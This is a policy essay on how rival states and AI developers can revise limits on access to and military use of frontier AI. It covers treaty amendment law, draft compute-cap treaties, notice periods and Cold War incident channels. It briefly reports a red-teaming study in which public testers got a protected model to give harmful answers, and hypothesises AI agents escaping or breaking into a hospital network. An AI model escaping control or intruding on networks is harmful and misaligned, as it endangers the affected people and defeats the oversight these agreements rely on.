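# Renegotiating Limits on AI Access and Military Use Between States That Distrust Each Other

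## What states and developers have promised about AI access and military use

Governments and AI companies have begun to promise limits on who may use the most capable AI models and on what armed forces may do with them. Some of these promises are between rival states, chiefly the United States and China, and others are between a government and the companies that supply it. AI changes so quickly that a limit can look pointless or dangerous within a year, so sooner or later one party asks to change it. This is hardest when the other party suspects that the request may be cover for a past breach or a plan to pull ahead. What has to happen then for the limit to survive, even in a looser or narrower form?

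Much depends on the kind of promise. A treaty, an understanding between two presidents, a procurement contract and an export rule all restrain somebody, but different people can change them, and some can be changed much faster than others.

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A limit on "frontier" systems with no numerical threshold therefore covers different models every few months, even if no one amends it. An access commitment is a promise or rule about who may obtain or use a model or the chips that run it, such as a ban on selling a chip to China. A deployment commitment is a promise or rule about what someone may use a system for, here mainly military purposes, such as a contract term against fully autonomous weapons. Commitments of one kind do not imply commitments of the other. An army may have full access to a model that it has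 promised never to use for choosing targets, and a state may own many chips without having promised anything about their use.

### Four forms, and who can change each

A treaty is the slowest of the four to change, because only its parties can amend it and an amendment normally binds only those that accept it. Negotiations on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, began in the spring of 2022, and the text opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty does little for the problem here. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin think tank GPPi, the negotiators exempted national security uses, and China was absent. GPPi thinks the exemptions will probably weaken the treaty, but that the compromises made it easier to adapt to new technology. Looser wording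 needs less amending, but it also restrains the parties less.

No binding treaty limits frontier AI between the United States and China.

The US and Chinese governments have made only a few political commitments, which are public promises that are not legally binding. At their White House meeting in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an incident channel, a line for warning the other state of a serious AI incident (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Leaders can change such promises at their next meeting or let them lapse before then, and a government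 that objects has no legal claim.

Informal understandings can be reached quickly, but they may leave no text to revise. The Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a government that wanted to change it would first have to agree with the other on what it was. Disagreement over what had been agreed ended several informal US-China deals in 2025, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

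The deal that Trump and Xi struck in October 2025 had more substance, but it was a political commitment made up of unilateral steps, and each government kept the legal power to reverse its own. China paused new restrictions on rare earth exports for a year, and the United States paused an expansion of its export control list. Trump said that "every year, we'll renegotiate the deal". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, then wrote the American half into its regulations as a suspension that ends on 9 November 2026 unless extended.

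A government and a developer can change a contract between them by signing a modification, without anyone else's consent. In July 2025 the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense in the contract papers) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build military prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these agreements and later amendments, drawing on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

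In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with technology companies to put AI on its classified networks. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists seven companies, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. The announced standard is "lawful operational use". According to a single unnamed person, one company's agreement also calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Anthropic, which had asked for contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, was not on the list and had sued the government.

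Outsiders have almost no say over such a contract and may be unable to find out its terms. The papers on OpenAI include an updated version, labelled P00003, with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that refuses military requests as rarely as possible. A separate document has both parties' signatures, dated 6 February 2026, agreeing to an expanded P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the clause came from an earlier draft, which the company had rejected. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the executed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and no page is marked as a draft, which weakens OpenAI's account but doesn't disprove it. A rival government can hardly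 treat the terms of such a contract as evidence of American restraint when a news organisation cannot find out which text is in force, even with a lawsuit.

The fastest form is the unilateral rule, which the issuing government can change by itself. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The rule ended in something closer to a bargain. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from the Commerce Secretary that lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, including reporting malicious activity to the government.

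Chip rules can change about as quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 chip for China, took effect on the day it was published, and the governing statute exempts such rules from prior notice and comment. Companies can object afterwards, in comments or in court. They have arguments against the bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access, which covers the renting of computing power in data centres abroad by companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says they have 60 days from publication to comment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover supplying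 computing capacity, and had supported a bill that would have extended them to it. Yet National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reads the bureau as now treating the ban as having applied since 2023, which would mean that it can sometimes change what a rule covers, even retroactively, without amending it.

The Chinese government has no formal role in this. It never promised to go without the chips, so it has no commitment of its own to renegotiate. It can influence the rule only by offering something in a wider deal, as it did in October 2025.

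### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Trump recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI) with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord resembles a political commitment, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms because the promises come from companies and no second government is involved.

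The one-page text sets out four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at some length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

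The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both comply while measuring different things. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduced the terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

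None of the accord's four layers restricts who may use a model or what an army may do with one, so it is neither an access commitment nor a deployment commitment in the sense used here. It bears on both because checking a later, stricter limit would require things like outside auditors and board records. The signatories are also to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings seem the most likely way for the accord's content to change. Non-signatories have no vote in them. The text also allows that lawmakers might one day turn the steps into law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the event without signing. Both their companies are among the suppliers for the military's classified networks.

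### The main commitments as of December 2026

| Commitment | Parties | Form | Date | Who can revise it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI (exempts national security) | States that ratify it; China absent from the negotiations | Treaty | Open for signature since September 2024 | Its parties | GPPi |
| Incident channel | United States, China | Political commitment | September 2026 | The two governments together; either can stop using it | The Straits Times |
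| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | United States, China | Political commitment, with no joint text | November 2026 | The two leaders | The Straits Times, VOA |
| Military prototype agreements | Department of War with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Contract | July 2025, with later amendments | The department and each company | Biddle |
| AI on classified military networks | Department of War with seven or eight companies | Contract | Announced May 2026 | The department and each company | Newsmax, The Decoder |
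| Licensing of H200-class chips for China | US government; binds exporters | Unilateral rule | 15 January 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Limits on remote access to advanced chips | US government; binds chip suppliers and data centres worldwide | Unilateral rule, with legal authority in doubt | Released 16 November 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security | National Law Review, WilmerHale |
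| Anthropic's undertakings on Fable, Mythos and future models | Anthropic, US Commerce Department | Undertakings that accompanied the end of a unilateral rule | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic and the department | The Indian Express |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US president, six companies | Voluntary accord | 29 September 2026 | The signatories; lawmakers could replace it with law | IANS |

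Only the two US-China rows are promises the rivals made to each other, and neither includes a number the parties could adjust, such as a chip count or a limit on training.

### Why a limit is harder to revise than to agree

When two states negotiate a first limit, failure leaves them where they were. Proposing one reveals little, since almost any state would like to see a rival restrained. Asking to revise a limit reveals more, because the state asking knows its reason and the other has to guess it. Technical progress may have made the old threshold meaningless, or the state may have already exceeded the limit and want to make that legal before anyone notices.

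How suspicious a request for a looser limit looks depends partly on how often honest parties make one. In a hypothetical case, a state puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 10 per cent. It believes that a cheater would ask for a looser limit 60 per cent of the time and an honest party 20 per cent of the time. The request alone then raises the estimated chance of cheating to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 per cent. If honest parties asked as often as cheaters, say because the agreement called for a review every year, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

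A request to tighten a limit can look like an attempt to keep the rival behind. The American record gives Chinese officials grounds for reading it that way. One stated aim of the January chip rule is to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

The party making the request could open itself to inspection, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why this often fails. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack or outcompete it. A deal is possible only if the least transparency that would convince the other side is below the level at which the inspected side would be safer with no agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great-power arms competition between the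 world wars and in the Cold War.

Their theory is about why arms control is rare in general, but it needs only a small extension to cover revising limits. A state whose suspicion has just risen from 10 to 25 per cent will need to see more than it did before, which raises the minimum level of inspection. For AI, that could mean revealing where data centres are, what runs on them and for whom. A rival could use the same information to learn how far behind the inspected state is and which sites to hack or bomb. A party that asks for a looser limit because it is weaker than its rival believes therefore has the most to lose from proving its weakness.

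The trade-off is milder between the two sides of a contract, because they are not preparing to fight each other. Biddle reports that all four of the July 2025 agreements contain an information-sharing provision with a two-way exchange of data. Anthropic and the Department of War had that provision but still fell out over which uses the company could refuse. More openness about compliance would not have settled the dispute, because it was about the terms themselves.

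## The rules for changing a limit: amendment, adjustment, expiry and withdrawal

A state that wants to loosen or leave a limit needs to know what it can do without its rival's consent. Treaties usually cover this in their amendment and withdrawal clauses. If a treaty has no such clauses, the default rules of international law apply, and these are slow.

### What the law provides when a treaty is silent

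The default rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969; official British text in FCDO 1980). The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the rules apply between the United States and China only where they are also customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

Under Article 39, the parties can amend a treaty by agreement. If a treaty has more than two parties, Article 40 gives each of them the right to be told of any proposed amendment and to join the negotiation. Parties that accept an amendment still owe the old obligations to any party that rejects it.

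An amendment that binds only the states that accept it works badly for a cap on AI training. Suppose three states have promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). If two of them agree to raise the cap to 10²⁵, they still owe the third state the old limit, so the amendment is useless to them until it accepts too. If the two lower the cap instead, the third can keep training up to the old limit. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some parties modify a treaty among themselves, but only if the change does not affect the others' rights and obligations and is compatible with the treaty's purpose. A looser cap for two states would probably fail these conditions, because the third signed to restrain both of them.

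The parties can also change what a limit covers without amending its text. Under Article 31, any later agreement between them on what a term means must be taken into account when interpreting the treaty. They could use such an agreement to settle whether a "training run" includes fine-tuning an old model. All the parties must agree, whereas an agency can reinterpret its own export rule without anyone's consent.

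Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause is harder than amending it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to withdraw if all the others consent. Otherwise, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a state normally has to leave the whole treaty, so a government that objects to one numerical limit can't drop it and keep the inspections unless the treaty or the other parties allow it.

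### Whether a leap in AI could release a party

Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, looks made for a government that an AI breakthrough has taken by surprise. It has four conditions:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of what they still have to do.
- The state invoking the change did not bring it about by its own breach.

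*Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, from the organisation that administers the Energy Charter Treaty, describes the rule in Article 62 as customary law that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*. Hungary cited political upheaval, the project's falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge as grounds for ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. The court held that these developments weren't completely unforeseen and that the old circumstances hadn't been an essential basis of consent. It also noted that the treaty had provisions that let the parties take account of new environmental norms by agreement.

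Ordinary fast progress in AI would almost certainly fail this test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that models trained at a given scale become rapidly more capable over time, and a state that signed a cap knowing this could hardly claim surprise. A new kind of AI that needed few specialised chips would be more likely to pass, especially if the preamble recorded the parties' assumption that dangerous training requires large clusters. But the paper discusses that possibility too, so a state might struggle to claim that it was unforeseen.

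The third condition may be the most awkward. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP requires the same restraint before and after a breakthrough, even though the breakthrough changes how much protection the cap gives and how much a state sacrifices by keeping it. Hungary's complaint about profitability was also about the value of the bargain, and it failed.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how a cap on training should end, Finke (2026) considers a different scenario most likely, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. This fits the second condition quite well, since few governments would accept a cap that lets outsiders overtake them. But Finke builds his withdrawal clause around this scenario, so parties that had signed the clause would have foreseen such a development.

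Even a state with a good claim must notify the other parties under Article 65, give its reasons, and wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure through the United Nations. Under Article 45, a state that learns of the change and then acts as though the treaty still stood can lose the right to invoke that change, so a government with doubts has reason to raise them at the next review. A successful claim allows only withdrawal, termination or suspension, so a state that wants a different limit still has to negotiate one.

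### When the promise is only political

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement "governed by international law". This excludes the American and Chinese promises on AI. Neither government would owe the other notice, reasons or a waiting period before redefining human involvement in military decisions, and either could drop one promise and keep the rest.

Leaders can still include treaty-style clauses in a political promise. The October 2025 trade deal, for example, paused the two governments' restrictions for one year. A promise to give 90 days' warning before dropping a limit would also have no legal force, but it would give the other side a date to prepare for, and dropping the limit without warning would be a clear sign of bad faith.

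### Slow amendments and fast technical changes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to wipe out humanity. It has published two versions of a draft treaty to prevent this. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in Scher and colleagues' paper. Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. MIRI calls the website version's numbers best guesses that would need further study, so the treaty needs a way to revise them.

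If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* separates amendments from technical changes. Any member can propose an amendment. The members consider it if a third of them support doing so, and it takes effect only if all accept it. A quicker route is also available if the treaty's Executive Council recommends a proposal, which then counts as approved unless a member rejects it within 90 days. This helps when every government would tolerate a change but some never get round to approving it, though a government with a slow legislature might have to reject a proposal just to gain time.

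The website version requires much less agreement for technical changes, which include new FLOP thresholds. A technical secretariat proposes the change to a Council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. The quorum is ten, so six states could change the cap for everyone, even if the United States and China both voted against it. Neither seems likely to accept this. Oddly, exempting a single activity, such as training a medical system above the cap, needs two-thirds of the Council, which is more votes than raising the cap for everyone would take.

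The secretariat's Director-General can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues give the power to far fewer states. Their Council begins with just the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and either state can veto a technical change. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, without a vote of the other members. This replaces the default rule that an amendment binds only those who accept it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it.

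The same veto can keep a cap in place after it has become too loose. If the Director-General lowered the threshold after a breakthrough, either government could restore the old one by withholding approval until the thirty days ran out. A state that gains from better training methods can therefore benefit without asking for a looser limit, because blocking a tighter one lets it build more capable systems under the existing cap as those methods improve.

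Both versions provide for a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues point out that the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it and have instead adapted it at reviews every five years. They chose a shorter interval because AI changes faster, and they say even three years may be too long.

### Leaving under the supreme-interests clause

Under Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the treaty has no end date, and a member can leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Arms control lawyers know this wording well. The word "decides" means that the member judges for itself whether this condition is met. It has to give twelve months' notice but, unlike a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it doesn't have to say which events it has in mind.

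The draft offsets that easy test with strict conditions on leaving. During the twelve months, the departing state must cooperate with inspectors until they can certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. If it later tries to develop superintelligence, the remaining members may act against it, with force as a last resort.

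Scher and colleagues concede that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They want barriers to withdrawal because one state's departure could set off a race. They also mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, and hardware locks that need regular approval from several states.

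This defeats most of the usual purpose of a supreme-interests clause. A state that leaves because it believes its rival is cheating wants to be free to catch up, but this clause would make it surrender the chips it would need to do so. Such a state might prefer to break the treaty, openly or secretly, rather than give notice and lose its chips. The clause would work better for the states whose departure is least worrying, those that have lost interest in advanced AI or object to the cost of inspections.

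### Agreements that expire or relax

MIRI's draft keeps the limit in force until the parties change it. Finke wants an agreement with an end date and with conditions, agreed in advance, for loosening the limit. He assumes that the NATO states and China have accepted a cap on training compute, which would rise in steps as the conditions are met. He also assumes that the members can't switch off each other's AI development, so the main deterrent to cheating is the damage to their reputations.

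None of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed defines when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty can end. They mostly set rules for a dissatisfied member to leave. He therefore grades seven possible conditions for ending a treaty himself, using four criteria: accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen), verifiability (whether the parties can tell that it has been met), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves a state that changes its mind) and precedent (the record of similar clauses).

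| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
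| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. His high rating for verifying an absence of incidents also looks generous. He acknowledges that it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. Between rivals, an accusation alone might delay relaxing the limit.

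Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, scores best on accuracy, the criterion Finke weights most heavily, but it is hard to write into a treaty. A treaty might require that a powerful model produce no harmful output when skilled people try to make it misbehave. Finke describes an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model. None of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit on evidence that wider testing soon contradicted.

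A global AI project would let its members set the pace of development together. But if a limit could be relaxed only once a particular state had joined the project, that state could delay the change by staying out.

Finke recommends combining a five-year agreement with relaxation conditions, which a new organisation would propose during that term. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or end it. The limits would apply while the members learn what a good condition would be. The conditions are central to the proposal, but nobody has written them yet, so they have no grade for accuracy.

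With an end date, a government that wants to keep the limit needs the others' agreement every time the term runs out, while one that wants to be rid of it can wait. Finke identifies part of this problem, noting that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could use its last years to prepare to rush ahead once it ends. The members might then need to restrict those preparations too, which would be harder to enforce.

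### Twelve months' notice or four

Finke also keeps a withdrawal clause, with only four months' notice. He derives that period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should let members stay ahead of that state. He cites data from Epoch AI, a research institute, showing that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, while the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four. If the outsider builds in four months and a member gives notice on the day construction starts, four months' notice frees the member just as the data centre is ready, while twelve months' notice would bind it for another eight months.

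The two periods differ because they protect different states. Finke's is short so that a departing member doesn't stay bound while an outsider overtakes it. MIRI's longer period gives the remaining members time to remove the departing member's chips and confirm that it can't race ahead. Finke's proposal doesn't need a year for dismantling, because the departing member is supposed to go on to train larger models.

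A four-month notice period is less secure than the calculation suggests. If the member notices the building site two months late, it remains bound for two months after the outsider has finished. Finke warns that construction could become faster, particularly near the smallest size that the agreement restricts. A member that already runs large data centres for permitted work wouldn't need to build anything and could begin a prohibited training run on the day its notice expires, so the others would have only four months to respond. By Finke's count, four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so it would be short but not highly unusual.

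Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every state able to build frontier AI had joined. The default rule in Article 56 would then make withdrawal very difficult, at least legally.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its numbers

The best precedent for changing a limit without a new treaty is the *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can amend it through the ordinary treaty process, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. They can also adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already lists, and an adjustment binds every party.

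An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol begins with a scientific and technical assessment. The secretariat must send the proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort, and the proposal needs a two-thirds majority to pass. Under Article 2(9)(d), quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision normally enters into force six months after the parties are formally notified.

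Under the original Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds of parties needed to approve a cut also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A later amendment, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of the developing countries with special terms under Article 5 and of all other parties, so neither group could impose a cut on the other.

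The parties have used the adjustment procedure repeatedly, including in 1992, 1995 and 1997, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. A change can take very little text. According to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which cut that figure by about a tenth. They adopted this change on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date it would bind every party. The United Nations also recorded that one meeting in 1997 adopted both adjustments and an amendment, each under its own procedure.

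For an AI cap, the voting rules may be more useful than the two-thirds figure. A test based on consumption would become one based on share of the world's AI computing power, and a state with more than half of that power could block any change. Separate majorities would be easier to adapt. A change might need the support of the United States, China and most other members, which would keep the two vetoes that Scher and colleagues want and still give the other members a say.

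The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent for how a state will react to losing a vote. According to Finke, no state has ever withdrawn from it, but its parties have never had to vote on each other's military prospects. A country that has to cut its use of a refrigerant faster than it would like pays more for cooling, whereas a country outvoted on AI training may believe it is less safe, which is a much stronger reason to leave.

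It is also slow for this purpose, because six months' warning before the meeting and six months' delay after the notification add up to at least a year.

### What happens to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years

A year matters because a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as better algorithms and data let developers get more from each operation. If training efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken *g^t* times as much computation when the parties signed. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by *g^t*.

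If the growth rate is 3 times a year, the same 10²⁴ FLOP can do 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much by the first three-yearly review. At 6 times a year, it can do 216 times as much. The table also includes a slower rate of 1.5 times a year for comparison.

| Efficiency growth per year | What the fixed cap buys after three years | Cap that holds capability constant | Time until the fixed cap is twice as loose | Time until it is ten times as loose |
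|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times as much | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 21 months | 68 months |
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 months | 15 months |

All three rates are assumed for this example, and the result is very sensitive to them. Doubling the rate from 3 to 6 makes an eightfold difference after three years. Using a single rate is also a simplification, since a new method may help large runs more than small ones, or improve programming more than biology. MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient training. This should slow the growth if the ban works, though Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop. No cap on training, however low, can prevent gains from new ways of prompting, which they say could make an old model much better at some tasks.

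Scher and colleagues place DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, just above the cap, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency had tripled every year since then, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the cap after about 15 months, in the spring of 2026.

If the constant-capability cap shrinks by a factor of 6 each year, it will eventually fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which states have to start reporting runs. A developer could then reach the capability the treaty set out to ban in a run it didn't have to report. To prevent this, the reporting threshold would have to come down with the cap.

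The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. MIRI's draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia AI chip) outside the monitored sites. Running at half its theoretical speed, such a cluster would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes cheating impractical. It would reach 3.7 × 10²² operations in under eight weeks and 4.6 × 10²¹ in a week. A lower cap keeps capability constant only if inspectors can also find much smaller clusters, and at some point that becomes intrusive and expensive. The parties might reasonably accept some loosening instead of continuing to lower the cap.

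States can choose a review interval based on how much loosening they will tolerate. To keep it within a factor of three, they would need a review every year if the limit loosens threefold a year, or about every seven months if it loosens sixfold a year. A conference every three years is far too slow for either rate. The slow schedule may not matter much under the website version of MIRI's draft, because the Council can change the threshold at any time. It matters more under Scher and colleagues' version, because the United States or China could block any change, both at conferences and between them.

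A better default would be a cap that falls on a schedule, for example by a factor of three each year, unless the parties agree on a different figure. A government that wanted to keep the old cap would have to ask for it and explain why. The yearly cut would arouse no suspicion, because no government would have had to request it. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would already test declared models to see what a given amount of training can achieve, and the parties could use those results to correct the schedule.

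## Giving notice of incidents and planned changes

Any change to a limit starts with one government notifying another of an incident or a planned action. It might warn that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) has broken into a foreign hospital's network, or give advance notice that it plans to loosen a limit, run a test or deploy a system. An incident warning has to go out within hours, while the facts are still unclear. Advance notice can and should wait until the sender has settled the details, because the receiver will compare what happens with what the sender promised.

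### What four Cold War agreements required

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, which some have likened to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original hotline was a teletype link, one of several Soviet-American arrangements for giving notice.

| Agreement | What called for a message | Timing | Route | What the receiver could do |
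|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | A "time of emergency", which the memorandum did not define | None set | Teletype link between the two governments | Reply, with no duty to do so |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | Mainly the hotline for urgent messages | Request information about unexplained nuclear incidents |
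| The same agreement | A planned missile launch beyond the sender's territory towards the other party | In advance | Hotline or diplomatic channels | Same as above |
| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies, and planned actions dangerous to ships or aircraft | Normally three to five days' warning of dangerous actions | Naval attachés for incidents, radio broadcasts to mariners for warnings | Raise complaints at a yearly review |
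| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched strategic ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals | Consult on how the agreement was working |

The 1963 memorandum required each government to keep its end of the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but the leaders could decide whether to write. Both sides used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967. Lyndon Johnson told Alexei Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, because he did not want Moscow to misread the flight.

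The 1971 agreement is a better model for AI because it created a duty to warn. It also required each side to report detections it could not explain, such as an unidentified object on radar, if they could create a risk of war. In the AI equivalent, a state that found an intruder in its power grid would ask the other state whether one of that state's AI agents had escaped.

The 1972 agreement left most incidents to naval officers, who met every year and could deal with a dangerous manoeuvre without involving a president. A similar arrangement would suit the many minor incidents that AI agents are likely to cause.

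A launch notice under the 1988 agreement contained the planned date, launch area and impact area, but it did not have to include the test's purpose or the missile's design. Each side could check the other's notices because its own satellites and radars would detect the launches. Governments have no comparable way to detect another country's training run or its quiet deployment of a model, so an AI notice with equally little detail would be much less reassuring.

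China has some experience with launch notices. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and the Pentagon said Beijing gave it some advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

### What an AI notice would have to contain

The two governments have not published a list of what either type of AI notice should contain. The table below proposes contents adapted from the Cold War terms.

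| | Incident warning | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The state whose company or armed forces run the system, or a state that has found an intrusion it can't explain | The government that is planning or has authorised the change |
| Receiver | A technical desk staffed day and night, which alerts leaders in grave cases | The office that manages the commitment, and any military or cyber unit that could mistake the event for an attack |
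| Timing | Within hours of the government learning of it, with updates | Early enough for the receiver to ask questions and adapt |
| Contents | When it began, which of the receiver's systems it touched, whether it is still going on, what the sender is doing to stop it, and the network addresses and accounts involved | The commitment concerned, the old and new terms or the planned activity, its dates and scale, the reason, and when the notice lapses |
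| What the receiver may ask | Whether the system has stopped, what it copied or altered, and that the sender keep the logs | What the change does and doesn't cover, and a meeting before it takes effect |

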